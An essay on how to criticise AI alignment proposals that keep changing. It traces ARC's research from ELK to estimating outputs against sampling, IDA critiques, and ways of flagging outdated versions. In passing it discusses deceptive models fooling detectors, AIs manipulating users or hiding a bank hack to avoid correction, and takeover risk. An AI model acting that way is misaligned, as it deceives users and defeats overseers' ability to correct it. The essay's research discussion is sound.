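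*A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, published in October 2024, gave a longer list of things ARC needed. ARC expected that explaining everything a model does would be too hard, so it wanted a way to concentrate on behaviour that could be catastrophic, a problem it calls capacity allocation. It also had to allow for facts that may have no explanation beyond experience, such as how many pawns a queen is worth in chess. In tests on small language models, a method inspired by heuristic explanations estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling, but no better than methods that search for inputs that trigger them.

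### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure, at least as accurately as random sampling does in about the same time. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and taking the mean. With 1/ε² samples, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. If a network answers yes to half of all inputs, for example, 10,000 samples typically give an estimate within about half a percentage point. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that a method meeting this goal exists for every kind of network. The method may use an explanation of the network that is about as long as the list of its parameters.

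ARC's first wording had a loophole because it allowed the explanation to contain the answer. The corrected wording requires accurate estimates on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. Both wordings appear in *Competing with sampling*, so a critic who stops at the first will attack a statement that ARC withdraws later on the same page.

The method must also be "mechanistic", which ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it may never assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a network accepts strings of 100 bits, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone then tries 100 strings, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^100, which is practically zero, until someone supplies a reason why the output is always 1. A deceptive model could behave well on every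 input anyone tries, so this caution can make sense even though it looks perverse for an ordinary network.

*Competing with sampling* starts from a simple safety plan, which is to build a detector for catastrophic outputs and train the model until the detector almost never fires. The plan's main weaknesses are that catastrophes may be too rare for sampling to find and that a model smarter than the detector may fool it. ARC's 2025 work addresses the first and mostly leaves the second for later. Yet a model that fools its detector poses much the same problem as a plan that fools the cameras in ELK. Better estimates of how likely catastrophes are would therefore be useful for safety without showing progress on ELK.

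ARC has since reported an estimation method that significantly outperforms sampling on wide multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network (*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, 2026). ARC had published the basic algorithm in 2022, but found the details that made it accurate only after it set out to beat sampling. The networks tested had random weights, so they had learned nothing. The result is good evidence that structural reasoning can beat sampling, but not that it can explain what a trained model has learned.

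### The two bets of 2026

Christiano set out the current plan in *Returning to ARC* after he came back as executive director. ARC would find explanations of how a model behaves during training, use them to predict how it will behave in new situations, and then train the model so that its predicted behavior is acceptable. He thinks success depends mainly on two bets.

The first bet is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls keep gathering on one side of the table, someone can eventually work out why. Christiano thinks this is very likely true of neural networks too. The second bet is that finding such explanations is practical. He hopes that if gradient descent can find a complex behaviour, a similar search can find the explanation without much more effort, but he puts the chance of this below 50%. ARC was already treating explanation as a search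 problem in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), so an objection made to that premise in 2022 would still apply in 2026.

He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Back in December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. By then ARC had a new strategy, and its supporters and critics could have disagreed about whether that counted as progress.

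The new plan is easier to check. In the comments under his post, Christiano said that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the networks in *AlgZoo* would be a huge milestone. *AlgZoo* is ARC's collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. He also said that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

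Christiano agrees that the plan will probably fail, so showing this doesn't refute it. He presents it as a backup in case existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, which he thinks is 20–30% likely. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. A critic would do better to argue that the plan's chance of success is far below 10%, that success would reduce the risk less than he thinks, or that the same researchers could do more good elsewhere.

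The 2021 problem comes last in this plan. Christiano told a commenter that ARC is working first on phenomena that a computation defines exactly, and will then move on to things people can observe. For facts behind the observations, such as whether a diamond is present, he has some ideas but "it's far from a complete story". In another reply, he imagined asking how likely an investigation of some incident would be to uncover something terrible. The estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless no investigation would reveal the attempt. The same difficulty arises with a camera that always shows a diamond, whether or not one is there.

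### How ARC announced the changes

In its 2024 overview, ARC publicly described most of the approaches in the 2021 report as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing". The notice makes the general change clear, but it appeared almost three years after the report, in a different document, and doesn't list the approaches. Someone who objects to penalising slow reporters, for example, can infer that ARC has probably dropped that approach, but can't confirm it from that sentence.

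Meanwhile, ARC kept sending readers to the report. In a 2025 job advertisement, *Researcher (expression of interest)*, it told applicants that the report describes its "high-level agenda". An older copy of ARC's home page describes its current work as formalising explanations, while the 2026 copy describes it as outperforming random sampling, but both refer readers to the same report for ARC's broader agenda and methodology.

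The notice and the links are consistent, because the problem and the way of working are still current and most of the strategies aren't. But a newcomer who follows the link from the home page finds a long document with no warning at the start, and much of it discusses strategies that ARC has abandoned. They could easily write a careful critique of one of those strategies without knowing it was out of date.

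The 2024 overview is also dated. In it, ARC called mechanistic anomaly detection its most promising approach to telling a model's mechanisms apart. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer lists it as optional and "mostly on the back burner", and adds that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He warns that the 2024 overview leaves out much of what ARC now considers central. Winer speaks for himself, not for ARC, and says that many of his colleagues are still optimistic about anomaly detection. It would be safest to call that strategy dormant.

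### Three critiques and what is left of them

Nate Soares argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* that ELK doesn't address what he sees as the central difficulty. He published it in July 2022, four months before ARC described anomaly detection. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He wrote the section on ELK as a dialogue with an imaginary version of the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, because Christiano had been on vacation when Soares last tried to understand ELK. He warned that he was probably misunderstanding the proposals he discussed, so the dialogue is good evidence of his worry but not of what ARC was proposing.

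He mainly objects to the problem itself, since he thinks even a good solution to ELK would fail at the critical moment. But he argues against a particular set-up, in which developers train a knowledge-reading component alongside the AI and a third system uses it to expose bad behaviour. He says new abilities might not come from gradient descent at all, just as most human technology came from culture and not from genes. He adds that the AI's concepts might become unreadable to the component right when the AI becomes dangerous.

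Christiano replied that this was too vague to guide research, and asked for a concrete example of a way an AI might think that would defeat ELK. He went through several sources of new ability himself, such as a model searching internally for better strategies, and found real problems but none he considered fatal.

The point about unreadable concepts only partly applies now. The explanations ARC now wants can be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm will read them. But the point still applies when ARC has to identify which part of an explanation corresponds to the diamond.

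Soares's point about where abilities come from seems more pressing now than in 2022. Winer says ARC plans to watch a network during training and record each structure as it forms. ARC thinks this is necessary because most cryptographers believe a finished program can be scrambled so that studying its code reveals nothing beyond what it does. If an AI gained important abilities after training, by keeping notes or learning from other AIs, a record of its training might not cover them. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* raised a similar worry about systems that keep learning once they are in use. Soares identified a problem that ARC's plan has to handle, though he hasn't shown that the plan fails.

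Dmitry Vaintrob's critique, a comment on the 2024 overview, is mostly about strategy. ARC had drawn a diagram of its research with heuristic explanations at the bottom, supporting everything else. Vaintrob thought the idea useful but saw no results to justify giving it that position. He compared ARC to the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from simple computational rules. Those rules may well be interesting without being the foundation of physics. Similarly, a better theory of when to treat parts of a network as independent may not be the best way to understand networks. He wanted ARC to test its assumptions on real models, for example by working out which independence assumptions suit a network that generates pictures of cat fur.

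In its reply, ARC called this probably the best critique of its agenda since it began work on heuristic explanations, and admitted that it hadn't fully answered the central concern. ARC also conceded that it had concentrated too much on one very specific form of explanation. The comment was not outdated when it appeared, and nobody at ARC dismissed it as such.

ARC has since answered part of the objection. Outsiders can check its methods against sampling, and the results on random networks show that the methods can pass this benchmark in at least one setting. Vaintrob mainly doubted that independence is the right starting point for trained networks, and the results don't show that it is. Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. He adds that continued failure to find good toy examples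 would be "a huge red flag".

Vaintrob also objected to ARC's way of working, and that objection still largely applies. He argued that a theory can be robust without covering every possible case. Physicists often rely on assumptions that hold under small disturbances, and he expected mathematics built around realistic networks to be simpler and more useful than mathematics with no assumptions. ARC could answer that training might push a deceptive model towards the cases such assumptions leave out. Neither side can settle this without knowing which properties of networks survive that pressure.

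David Matolcsi wrote the third critique, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), after working at ARC for a little more than a year. He explains why he became sceptical and objects to ARC's strategy. One of his posts, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, covers obstacles to that method. Its objections have little force against the 2026 plan while anomaly detection is only optional, but they would matter again if ARC revived the method.

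Matolcsi's objection about finding explanations is different: he argued that capacity allocation is crucial for explaining anything interesting, that it seems extremely hard, and that nobody at ARC knew how to do it. ARC had itself listed this as an open problem in 2024. A later reply on behalf of ARC described explaining purely computational systems as a separate problem, in which researchers can't excuse a failure by saying that some facts come only from experience. This makes the programme easier to test but doesn't solve capacity allocation.

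Christiano now wants to capture all the structure a network has learned, and to work out as much of the remaining, patternless detail as the available computing power allows. That would leave ARC with fewer choices about what to explain. It would also require a search that finds every learned structure in a very large model using about as much computing power as training it, a bet Christiano himself thinks will probably fail. Winer is right that Matolcsi's critique is older than much of ARC's current work, but its main objection still applies to the 2026 plan.

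## Writing a critique of a proposal that is still changing

Matolcsi covered anomaly detection in a separate post, so readers can set it aside and still use the rest of his critique. Other critics can make their work equally easy to reuse by following seven steps. Each step involves a choice that depends mostly on how much is at stake.

1. Name the document, its date and what the author claims for the proposal. The author's own text is the best authority, but someone else's summary may be clearer and more widely read. A critic can work from the summary and check each premise against the original. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders explained that Christiano claimed only that he could build an agent as capable as some known unaligned algorithm. He didn't claim that it would never misunderstand a command or cause a catastrophe, so showing that it might do either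 doesn't refute him.

2. Say where you looked for later changes, and when. For a forum reply, an hour with the author's recent posts and the comments under the original is enough. If the critique could sway a funding decision, trace the full history. Readers who know of a later change can then see whether the critic missed it.

3. List the premises that the conclusion needs. Defenders find a short list harder to escape, but a long one explains the argument better. Luca Rade, who entered Christiano's *Prize for probable problems*, chose a long list. Rade granted that the human overseer makes no mistakes and that several unsolved problems have solutions, then argued that five remaining problems would together stop IDA from producing an agent that leaves people in control. The argument used all five, so solving any one would break it, though Rade allowed that fewer might be enough.

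4. Say what revision would answer the objection. Naming a particular fix gives the author something to try. A condition that every fix must meet is harder to write, but the author can't get round it with a slightly different change. Christiano gave prize entrants a condition of this kind for cost. He wanted the extra cost of alignment, as a proportion of the cost of an unaligned system, to fall towards zero as AI became more complex. A constant proportion would make him pessimistic, and he would consider the approach doomed if the extra cost grew faster than the cost of the unaligned system.

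5. Where the author has left a choice open, say which variants the objection covers. Covering them all is fairer, but three open choices with two options each already make eight variants. It is usually enough to separate variants where the choice changes the verdict. Rade needed only one sentence for this, because the argument applied equally to high- and low-bandwidth overseers.

6. Ask the author, if the cost is reasonable. Asking before publication catches misreadings early, while publishing first is quicker and lets everyone see the answer. Christiano's reply to *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* shows what a critic can gain. He separated his disagreements with the post's description of his view from his disagreement with its argument, and listed the conclusions he accepted. But authors are busy, and he warned prize entrants that he probably couldn't engage much with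 most objections. Two weeks is a reasonable time to wait, and silence doesn't mean that the author agrees.

7. When the proposal changes, add a dated note at the top. Rewriting the critique would keep it accurate, but readers could no longer tell what it originally attacked, and old replies to it would stop making sense. Nobody can follow a proposal for ever, so the note should also give the date of the last check.

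### Armstrong's objection, rewritten

On 27 March 2018 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of IDA. He relied mainly on Cotra's summary and linked to it. That summary was online by 5 March, when habryka (2018) recommended it to other forum users in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*.

Armstrong's first objection was that "preserving alignment" from one round to the next isn't a valid idea. He wrote T[n] for the tasks that the nth agent attempts and P[n] for the policies it can choose from. He agreed that developers could probably find a process where, if agent n is aligned on T[n] using P[n], then agent n+1 is also aligned on T[n] using P[n]. But agent n+1 will face harder tasks, T[n+1], with more options, P[n+1]. A spam filter, for example, is aligned with its users as long as it can't influence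 who sends or receives messages, but we can't infer from this what it would do if it could.

A defender could naturally reply that the new agent learns from a person working with copies of the old one, and that each copy does only the kind of subtask it already does safely. Armstrong answered this elsewhere in his post, arguing that whether a subtask is harmless often depends on the whole plan. Cutting someone is usually wrong, but surgeons do it to help. An agent driving someone to a meeting may have to decide whether it can run over a pigeon, and the answer changes if the bird is the last male of its species. If every copy needs the full context, the scheme loses the division of labour that was its main attraction. The first objection depends on this point, though Armstrong presented the two separately.

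With the target, premises and answering revision stated, the objection could have read like this:

> This objection concerns IDA as Ajeya Cotra's summary describes it (online by 5 March 2018). As of 27 March, Christiano's own posts also say that agents should be corrigible, which means that they try to help the user and keep the user in control. The summary omits this. The objection has three premises: (1) whether an agent is aligned depends on its tasks and on what it is able to do; (2) each round gives the next agent harder tasks and more options; and (3) dividing a new task into familiar subtasks doesn't make it safe, because a helper often can't judge a subtask without knowing the whole plan. It follows that even if every agent so far has been aligned on its own tasks, the next one may not be aligned on its tasks. Answering the objection would require a property that makes agents safe,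 and a reason to expect them to keep it as their tasks and options grow. Corrigibility is a candidate, but its supporters need to explain why an agent that leaves people in control of small decisions will also do so with large ones. The objection applies to both high- and low-bandwidth overseers, but not to a plan that stops after a few rounds and uses the resulting agents only to help with alignment research.

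The last sentence comes from Armstrong. He said he would have written a very different post if he had thought people saw IDA as a way to amplify human abilities moderately and then work on the harder problems. A commenter who worked with Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide up difficult questions, replied that this was one of the main uses Ought had in mind, so the exception covered a plan that somebody actually held.

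The second step would have helped Armstrong most. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often commented on Christiano's work, pointed out in a comment on the post that Cotra's summary leaves out corrigibility, which is central to how the scheme is supposed to work. Two weeks later, Armstrong acknowledged the omission in *The limits of corrigibility* and named the two Christiano posts he was now using. He also added a link at the top of his original critique.

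His new argument was that an AI can't be corrigible in the strong sense without working out what people value. He imagined a valet who brings photo albums to an ageing billionaire who is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The valet can change the outcome by choosing which photos go on top. If the billionaire instead asks what makes a charity good, almost any answer will shape his values, and the valet can't tell education from manipulation without some idea of what those values should become. An AI that knew what they should become could act on that knowledge, and corrigibility would add little.

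Christiano replied that the user can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve. An AI trying to manipulate the user would then have to tell more and more elaborate lies, which is a much clearer failure than an ill-chosen photo. Armstrong thought this was a better version of corrigibility than any he had seen, but he didn't think it helped much when the AI has to work out the user's preferences.

A careful critic would have added another note that September, after Armstrong discussed the objection with Christiano. Christiano confirmed that an "aligned" agent, as he used the word, also assesses its successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's ability to do the same. Armstrong accepted that this property passes from round to round, but found it far less intuitive. If the agents have the property, the rewritten conclusion doesn't follow, and the dispute is about whether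 people can give it to the first agent. Armstrong doubted that any definition of "aligned" would describe a property that both passes from round to round and is enough for safety.

The objection is weaker against the experiments OpenAI described later in 2018. Those models only answered questions, so their options stayed much the same as their tasks grew harder. The objection would matter again if someone let such a model act on its answers.

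### Arguments against a whole family of fixes

Armstrong also described how IDA might produce agents that manipulate people. Suppose a person asks several copies of an agent for a plan and stops as soon as one offers something appealing. Training on the result favours agents that win approval quickly, and after a few rounds they may be very good at manipulation. He thought developers could easily patch this example and a second one, but that he could find more. He considered patching holes until nobody can find another a disastrous way to make something safe.

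An argument that rules out a whole family of patches is therefore much more useful than one example. Christiano asked for such arguments when he announced his $10,000 prize on 8 March 2018. He knew his approach had many possible problems and listed several himself, so one more would tell him little. He wanted "a universal quantifier over potential solutions", meaning a claim about every way of solving a problem.

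Wei Dai asked how anyone could establish that, since a proof about one formal definition of the problem might not apply to another. Christiano admitted he had phrased it sloppily. He wanted an informal argument that nobody would find a way around the problem, and doubted a mathematical proof would be convincing on its own. He compared this to cryptography, where people rely on codes without ruling out every possible attack.

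Christiano gave examples of criticism that had already changed his mind. A comment by Wei Dai led him to lower his goals for security amplification, the attempt to make a group of agents harder to corrupt than any one member. In *Universality and security amplification*, he credits Dai with an example about translation and accepts that an agent might end up knowing no French. Other arguments, partly from MIRI researchers, made him pessimistic about using a large collection of models to get honest behaviour.

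His remaining example, Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, comes closest to ruling out a family. It concerns an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program and gives more weight to simpler ones. One such program might simulate a universe whose inhabitants predict correctly until people rely on the predictor for an important decision, and then send a manipulative message. Taylor goes through the possible fixes in turn:

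- Developers could design the predictor to take account of where in the universe someone is using it. But aliens could run many simulations of that situation, so that most copies of the predictor would be under their control.
- The predictor could ignore simulations. But aliens with enough resources could build real planets that look just like Earth.
- The predictor could give more weight to planets with more influence over the universe. But if the weights are even slightly wrong, aliens can exploit the mistake by giving their planets a region that the formula overrates.

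Setting the weights correctly requires knowing which parts of the universe matter before the predictor has learned anything about it. Every weighting scheme has this problem, and Christiano became very sceptical of them all. But Taylor did not rule out another family of approaches, which penalises explanations that need a lot of computation. Taylor doubted that the best-known penalty would work, though a much harsher one might.

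Wei Dai won $5,000 for *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* and the surrounding discussion. People may be able to use their sense of what is helpful only when they see a whole request, just as a translator needs the whole sentence. An AI that learns from overseers who see whole requests risks learning from corrupted people. One that learns from people who see only small pieces misses much of what they know and becomes too literal. Wei Dai replied to the obvious fix, letting the AI consult other people later, that it would face the same choice with them.

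The argument covers any fix that relies on learning from people, but it leaves two gaps. First, a commenter wondered whether pieces of some middle size might be safe enough and informative enough. Second, Christiano asked less of corrigibility than Wei Dai did. If a user tells an AI to make money and it hacks a bank without realising that the user would object, Christiano would call that incompetence. He would call the AI incorrigible if it hid the hack to avoid being corrected. Wei Dai later added a note at the top of the post saying that it uses the word differently from Christiano.

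Langlois won $3,000 for arguing that giving each overseer less to read may not protect the group. A group that can answer general questions can probably carry out any computation. An attacker could then split a harmful program into harmless-looking pieces, and the group would run it without any member becoming corrupted. Langlois pointed out that systems often become able to carry out any computation by accident, and that hackers already take over computers by stringing together fragments of legitimate code. Smaller pieces might even make the attack harder to notice. Saunders won the remaining $2,000 for distinguishing high-bandwidth from low-bandwidth oversight, which Christiano classed as a clarification rather than a new objection.

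None of the winners showed that every fix must fail. Wei Dai concluded only that it wasn't clear how an AI could learn corrigibility safely. So Christiano was willing to pay for much less than he had asked for, including a clear account of his own position.

His request still puts a heavy burden on critics. A critic may need weeks to show why a one-sentence patch fails. Outsiders also can't easily list all the possible fixes to a scheme that exists partly in its author's head. Christiano conceded that he hadn't explained his ideas clearly and that the contest wasn't "intended to be 'fair'". But he was deciding whether to continue his research, so it was reasonable to ask whether a problem was permanent. A company deciding whether to rely on IDA should instead require the scheme's defenders to show that it works.

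Critics of unfinished research can test the two or three most natural patches and look for a shared reason why they fail. A defender who proposes another patch should then explain why that reason doesn't apply to it. This takes far less work than proving that every fix fails, and it prevents defenders from answering with one small change after another.

### When an old version is the right target

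Critics sometimes have good reason to attack a version that its author has abandoned, such as when other people still use, teach or cite it. An online textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, presents iterated amplification as a method that could in theory scale human oversight "to any task". By 2021 Christiano was saying that the method didn't handle every case, so students may need the objection more than he does. But a long critique may make an abandoned scheme look more important than it is, and a short message asking the teachers to update the chapter might do more good. The critique is worth writing if many people rely on the old version or the teachers won't update the chapter. It should name the people who still use the scheme and not suggest that its author still defends it.

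Another reason to criticise an old version is that the later one keeps the disputed assumption, which the old text may state more plainly. Armstrong's post on corrigibility is a response to IDA, but people were still linking to it in 2025 because they were still arguing about corrigibility. However, the critic could attack the later version directly instead, and the assumption may matter less there if the new method has a second safeguard that works even when the assumption is false. A critic who uses the old text should quote the later document where the assumption reappears and explain what would go wrong in the new method if it is false.

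The third reason is that the successor may be too vague to assess. For example, ARC's first account of anomaly detection was much harder to test than the training strategies it replaced. But the authors may have dropped the old version because of the flaw the critic has found, in which case readers learn nothing about the new version from another refutation of the old one. The critic can still say that the old version is the latest one detailed enough to test, and list what the new one would have to specify. At most, the critic can conclude that nobody has yet shown that the new version avoids the problem.

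### Three common failures

Some critics cite only summaries. Readers can easily spot this when every link leads to someone other than the proposal's author, or when the critique never mentions a term that the author uses constantly. Armstrong's first post, for example, never mentions corrigibility. Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* describes Cotra's summary as easy to understand but limited in scope. Armstrong at least named his source, so Wei Dai could identify within days what was missing.

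Some critiques mix premises from two versions of a proposal. A critic can check for this by writing the source document and date beside each premise, then looking for one version that contains them all. If there isn't one, the critic may have refuted a scheme that nobody proposed. Combining sources is fair when the complaint is that supporters promise incompatible things. Wei Dai made that complaint about the hope, stated in Cotra's summary, that IDA will be both aligned and as capable as the best systems. Wei Dai thought it could achieve one or the other, depending on how finely people divided the tasks. Christiano answered that he was trying to match only certain AI techniques, and agreed that the summary's wording was slightly misleading if human experts count as a source of harmful data.

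The third failure is to hedge until nothing is left to dispute. Critics have done this when no revision or experiment could prove them wrong, as with "Amplification may face difficulties under some interpretations." They can be honest about their doubts by attaching them to particular claims. Armstrong did this with his fourth objection, that solving the problems he had listed would leave little for IDA to do. He called it the weakest and least certain part of his critique, but still stated it clearly enough to be disputed.

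## Who should track and flag the current version

A critic can say which version they are criticising and where they looked for changes, but they can only find changes that somebody recorded. Authors, critics, publishers, forums, and those who survey or teach the field could all keep that record. Christiano's online series on IDA illustrates what happens when none of them clearly has the job.

### Five years without an update

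Many posts in the series date from 2018. Christiano's introduction presents IDA as "one current approach to alignment". In 2021 a newcomer asked in the comments whether IDA was still current, and Christiano replied. Another commenter called the question a very good point, recalled that Christiano was writing new posts about his more recent approach, and offered to ask him when they next met how best to update the series. The introduction still had the same wording on 1 September 2026.

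The newcomer in this exchange noticed the problem, Christiano gave a careful answer, and a third person volunteered to follow it up. But the volunteer was waiting for a chance meeting, and Christiano may well have thought his reply had settled the matter. Someone who reads only the introduction has no particular reason to look for that reply.

A good update would have taken some thought, because calling the whole series outdated would be wrong. The first part explains the problem that IDA is meant to solve, and researchers are still working on that problem. The second part gives the intuitions behind the scheme, and the third describes the scheme itself. The last two parts discuss its missing pieces, which Christiano considered some of the most important open questions in alignment. A short notice could have separated these:

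> Many of these posts date from 2018. Christiano has since stopped developing the scheme in part three, though in 2021 he still thought it could work. His reply in the comments explains its limits. Parts one and two don't depend on the details of the scheme. This note was last checked in September 2026.

Someone who knew the history could write this in about ten minutes.

### What each candidate can do

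Authors know best which version of their proposal is current. Only ARC could say with authority in 2024 that it had dropped most of its 2021 approaches, because outsiders could see only that it had stopped writing about them. But authors are busy, and those who have lost interest in a proposal have little reason to update its page.

Authors can also gain from never saying which version is current, because they can then answer each objection with whichever version escapes it. They can benefit this way without being dishonest. In one online discussion, Christiano defended describing IDA as a very general framework, because doing so had narrowed his search and made his research more concrete much faster. He also admitted that he had probably been naive to hope to keep this kind of analysis separate from "flag planting", or staking a claim to ideas. He hoped he hadn't made it harder for other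 people to get credit for work that happened to fit the framework. A framework that broad is useful to its author, but its breadth makes it hard for anyone to tell when it has been superseded.

Critics are the obvious people to check their own claims, but they can't see changes that the author hasn't published. Some also have a reason not to look very hard, because an early version is often easier to refute. Their corrections appear beside the critique, where people who read only the proposal won't find them.

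Publishers and forums control the page where a proposal appears, so they can post a notice that every visitor will see, even after the author has left the field. But they usually can't judge whether the proposal has been superseded, and a forum that labelled work outdated against the author's wishes would be taking a side in the argument.

They also control only their own copy. The Illinois News Bureau notes that several sites may hold copies of a scientific paper and that not all of them will show a retraction. Forum posts have the same problem. Arb Research, which compiles a yearly survey of technical AI safety, wrote in an early copy of its 2025 edition that Chinese AI companies "don't attempt to be safe". A later copy has "often don't attempt". A critic who found the early copy could rebut a claim that Arb had already softened.

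Survey writers and teachers write for the people who most need to know what is current, but their material lags behind the research. In February 2026, BlueDot Impact's audio page for Barnes and Christiano's debate update still included their statement that they had no fix for obfuscated arguments. The page didn't date the original text, which is from December 2020, or mention prover-estimator debate, which had been public for eight months. A student could easily conclude that nobody had made progress on the problem.

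A teacher's remark about the state of a field can also spread without the evidence behind it. In *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, a forum user had gathered from BlueDot's course material that people no longer expected IDA to work, and asked whether this was true, but nobody replied. The user knew that Ought was mostly inactive after its attempts to divide up questions failed. But Ought had concentrated on pieces that someone could finish quickly, and the user doubted that IDA needs this. If it doesn't, Ought's failure is evidence against one version of IDA and much weaker evidence against the others.

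### Three principles for dividing the work

One principle is that whoever makes a claim must check it, which is fair to critics and applies equally to defenders. Someone who dismisses an objection as outdated is claiming that a later version of the proposal exists and no longer needs the disputed premise, so they should be able to name that version and the premise.

Used alone, though, the principle wastes a lot of time. If two hundred people a year each spend an hour finding out whether IDA is current, they spend two hundred hours on a question Christiano could settle in ten minutes. They also need a reliable record to check. A careful critic who consulted the introduction in 2022 would have found the word "current" on a page Christiano curated, which looks like the best possible evidence. The word is itself an assertion, so the principle also gives Christiano some responsibility for checking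 it.

A second principle is that whoever changes position must say so. This gives the job to the person who knows about the change, and it fits the earlier account of commitment. Christiano did explain his position when someone asked, but in a place that most readers of the old text would never see. The principle should therefore also require authors to announce the change where people find the old version.

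It is also hard to apply to gradual changes. Christiano moved away from IDA in stages, and an author in that position may never feel there is anything to announce. A more practical rule is that an author who answers a question about a proposal's status should copy the answer to the top of the proposal's page.

The third principle is that whoever can do the job with the least effort should do it. For the IDA series that was probably Christiano, who had already written the answer and curated the page. But that person still has to spend time on work that benefits other people, and the principle gives them no reason to do it, so someone else may need to prompt them.

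Searching everything an author has published has become much faster since 2021, because language models can do it in minutes. This makes it more reasonable to expect critics and survey writers to check for the current version. But a search can't find a change of mind that the author never wrote down.

### Ways of flagging a version

Researchers, publishers and standards bodies use several systems for marking old texts. The systems differ mainly in who has to keep the markings up to date.

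| Method | Who does the work | What readers learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status line at the top | Author | Whether to rely on the text | Often has no date, and can itself become outdated |
| Change log | Author or maintainer | What changed and when | Small edits can bury the important ones |
| Link to a successor | Author or forum | Where to go next | Doesn't show which parts of the old text still hold |
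| arXiv version numbers | Author uploads each revision, and the site numbers and keeps it | That this paper has changed | Don't connect a paper to a separate successor |
| "Obsoletes" field in internet standards | Authors of the new document, with a central editor | Which document replaces which | Needs people to agree on a successor |
| Crossmark | Publisher registers each update with Crossref | Whether the publisher has recorded a correction or retraction | Readers have to click on it |
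| Dated behaviour specifications | Company staff | Which text applied on a given date | Needs an organisation to maintain it |

Adding a status line takes the least effort. The researcher Neel Nanda labels his draft of *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape* "Partially published, the rest abandoned, extremely out of date". This is a much better warning than anything in the introduction to the IDA series, but it is undated and doesn't specify which parts have aged. His short account of debate, for example, is still a fair outline of the basic idea. Further down, he still describes the draft as a guide to what alignment researchers "are actually doing today", which could mislead anyone who skipped the status line.

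Version numbers work well when the author revises a single paper, as with the corrected prover-estimator paper. They don't help a reader of the 2018 debate paper find the 2023 protocols, because those are in a separate paper.

Internet engineers track versions better. Their standards documents, known as RFCs, never change after publication. To revise a standard, engineers publish a new RFC that lists at the top which older ones it "updates" or "obsoletes", and the editor then marks the older ones to match in the index. An updated RFC still applies, with changes, while an obsolete one has been replaced. Alignment researchers could use the same two words. For example, the 2020 rules for debate updated the 2018 protocol, while ARC's anomaly detection replaced its earlier training strategies. But researchers should use "obsoletes" only for their own work, because calling a rival's proposal obsolete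 is an argument that others may reasonably dispute.

Crossmark, a button that publishers can put on an article's web page and in its PDF, partly addresses the problem of scattered copies. Crossref, a non-profit that registers identifiers for scholarly work, provides the button. A reader who clicks it in a PDF saved years ago sees any updates the publisher has registered since. But most alignment proposals that first appear as forum posts have no such publisher to register updates.

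AI companies have a stronger reason to keep versions separate, because their specifications describe how products should behave. OpenAI, for example, publishes its Model Spec in dated releases and keeps the earlier ones online, so critics can easily specify which version they mean. Arb Research lists one critique called *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, and readers can tell roughly what it targets from the title. A company can also pay someone to maintain these records, which a researcher who posts ideas in their spare time usually can't do.

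### Whether readers notice a flag

The best large-scale evidence comes from retracted scientific papers. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) searched about two million open-access articles for passages citing the 7,813 retracted papers that PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, listed in August 2020. They counted a citation as post-retraction only if it appeared after the calendar year of the retraction, so the citing authors normally had time to see the notice. Only 722 of the 13,252 post-retraction passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Authors also cited the papers in the same way before and after retraction.

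The 5.4% figure is evidence that very few people who go on citing a retracted paper warn their readers. It is weaker evidence about how many authors notice a retraction, because an author who notices will often leave the paper out and so not appear in the count. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier study of 250 retracted articles that compared equal periods before and after retraction. Citations fell for 240 of them. Papers tend to lose citations as they age anyway, so the notices may not explain the whole fall.

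Publicity seems to make citations much more likely to acknowledge a retraction. *The Lancet* partly retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism in 2004 and fully retracted it in 2010. In one study that Hsiao and Schneider summarise, 38.2% of citations from 2005 to 2010 acknowledged the retraction, compared with 71.7% from 2011 to 2018. For two retracted Covid-19 papers, the figure was 47.5%. Authors often cite notorious papers because they are notorious, which raises these figures. Few changes to alignment proposals will make the news, so the low figures are probably the better guide.

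People who rely on someone else's account of a work also miss a notice on the original. In one case study, 35 articles described a retracted paper's methods or results after the retraction. Other authors cited those articles 161 times, and in 23 cases they relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it directly. Similarly, a critic of IDA who has read only a summary won't see a notice on Christiano's page unless they follow the link.

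A review published in 2021 found that more than half of retracted Covid-19 papers were still available in their original form with no sign of the retraction. *Recommendations from the Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science* (Schneider, Woods and colleagues, 2021), which drew on published research, interviews and a workshop, includes the visibility of a paper's status in its account of why people keep citing retracted work.

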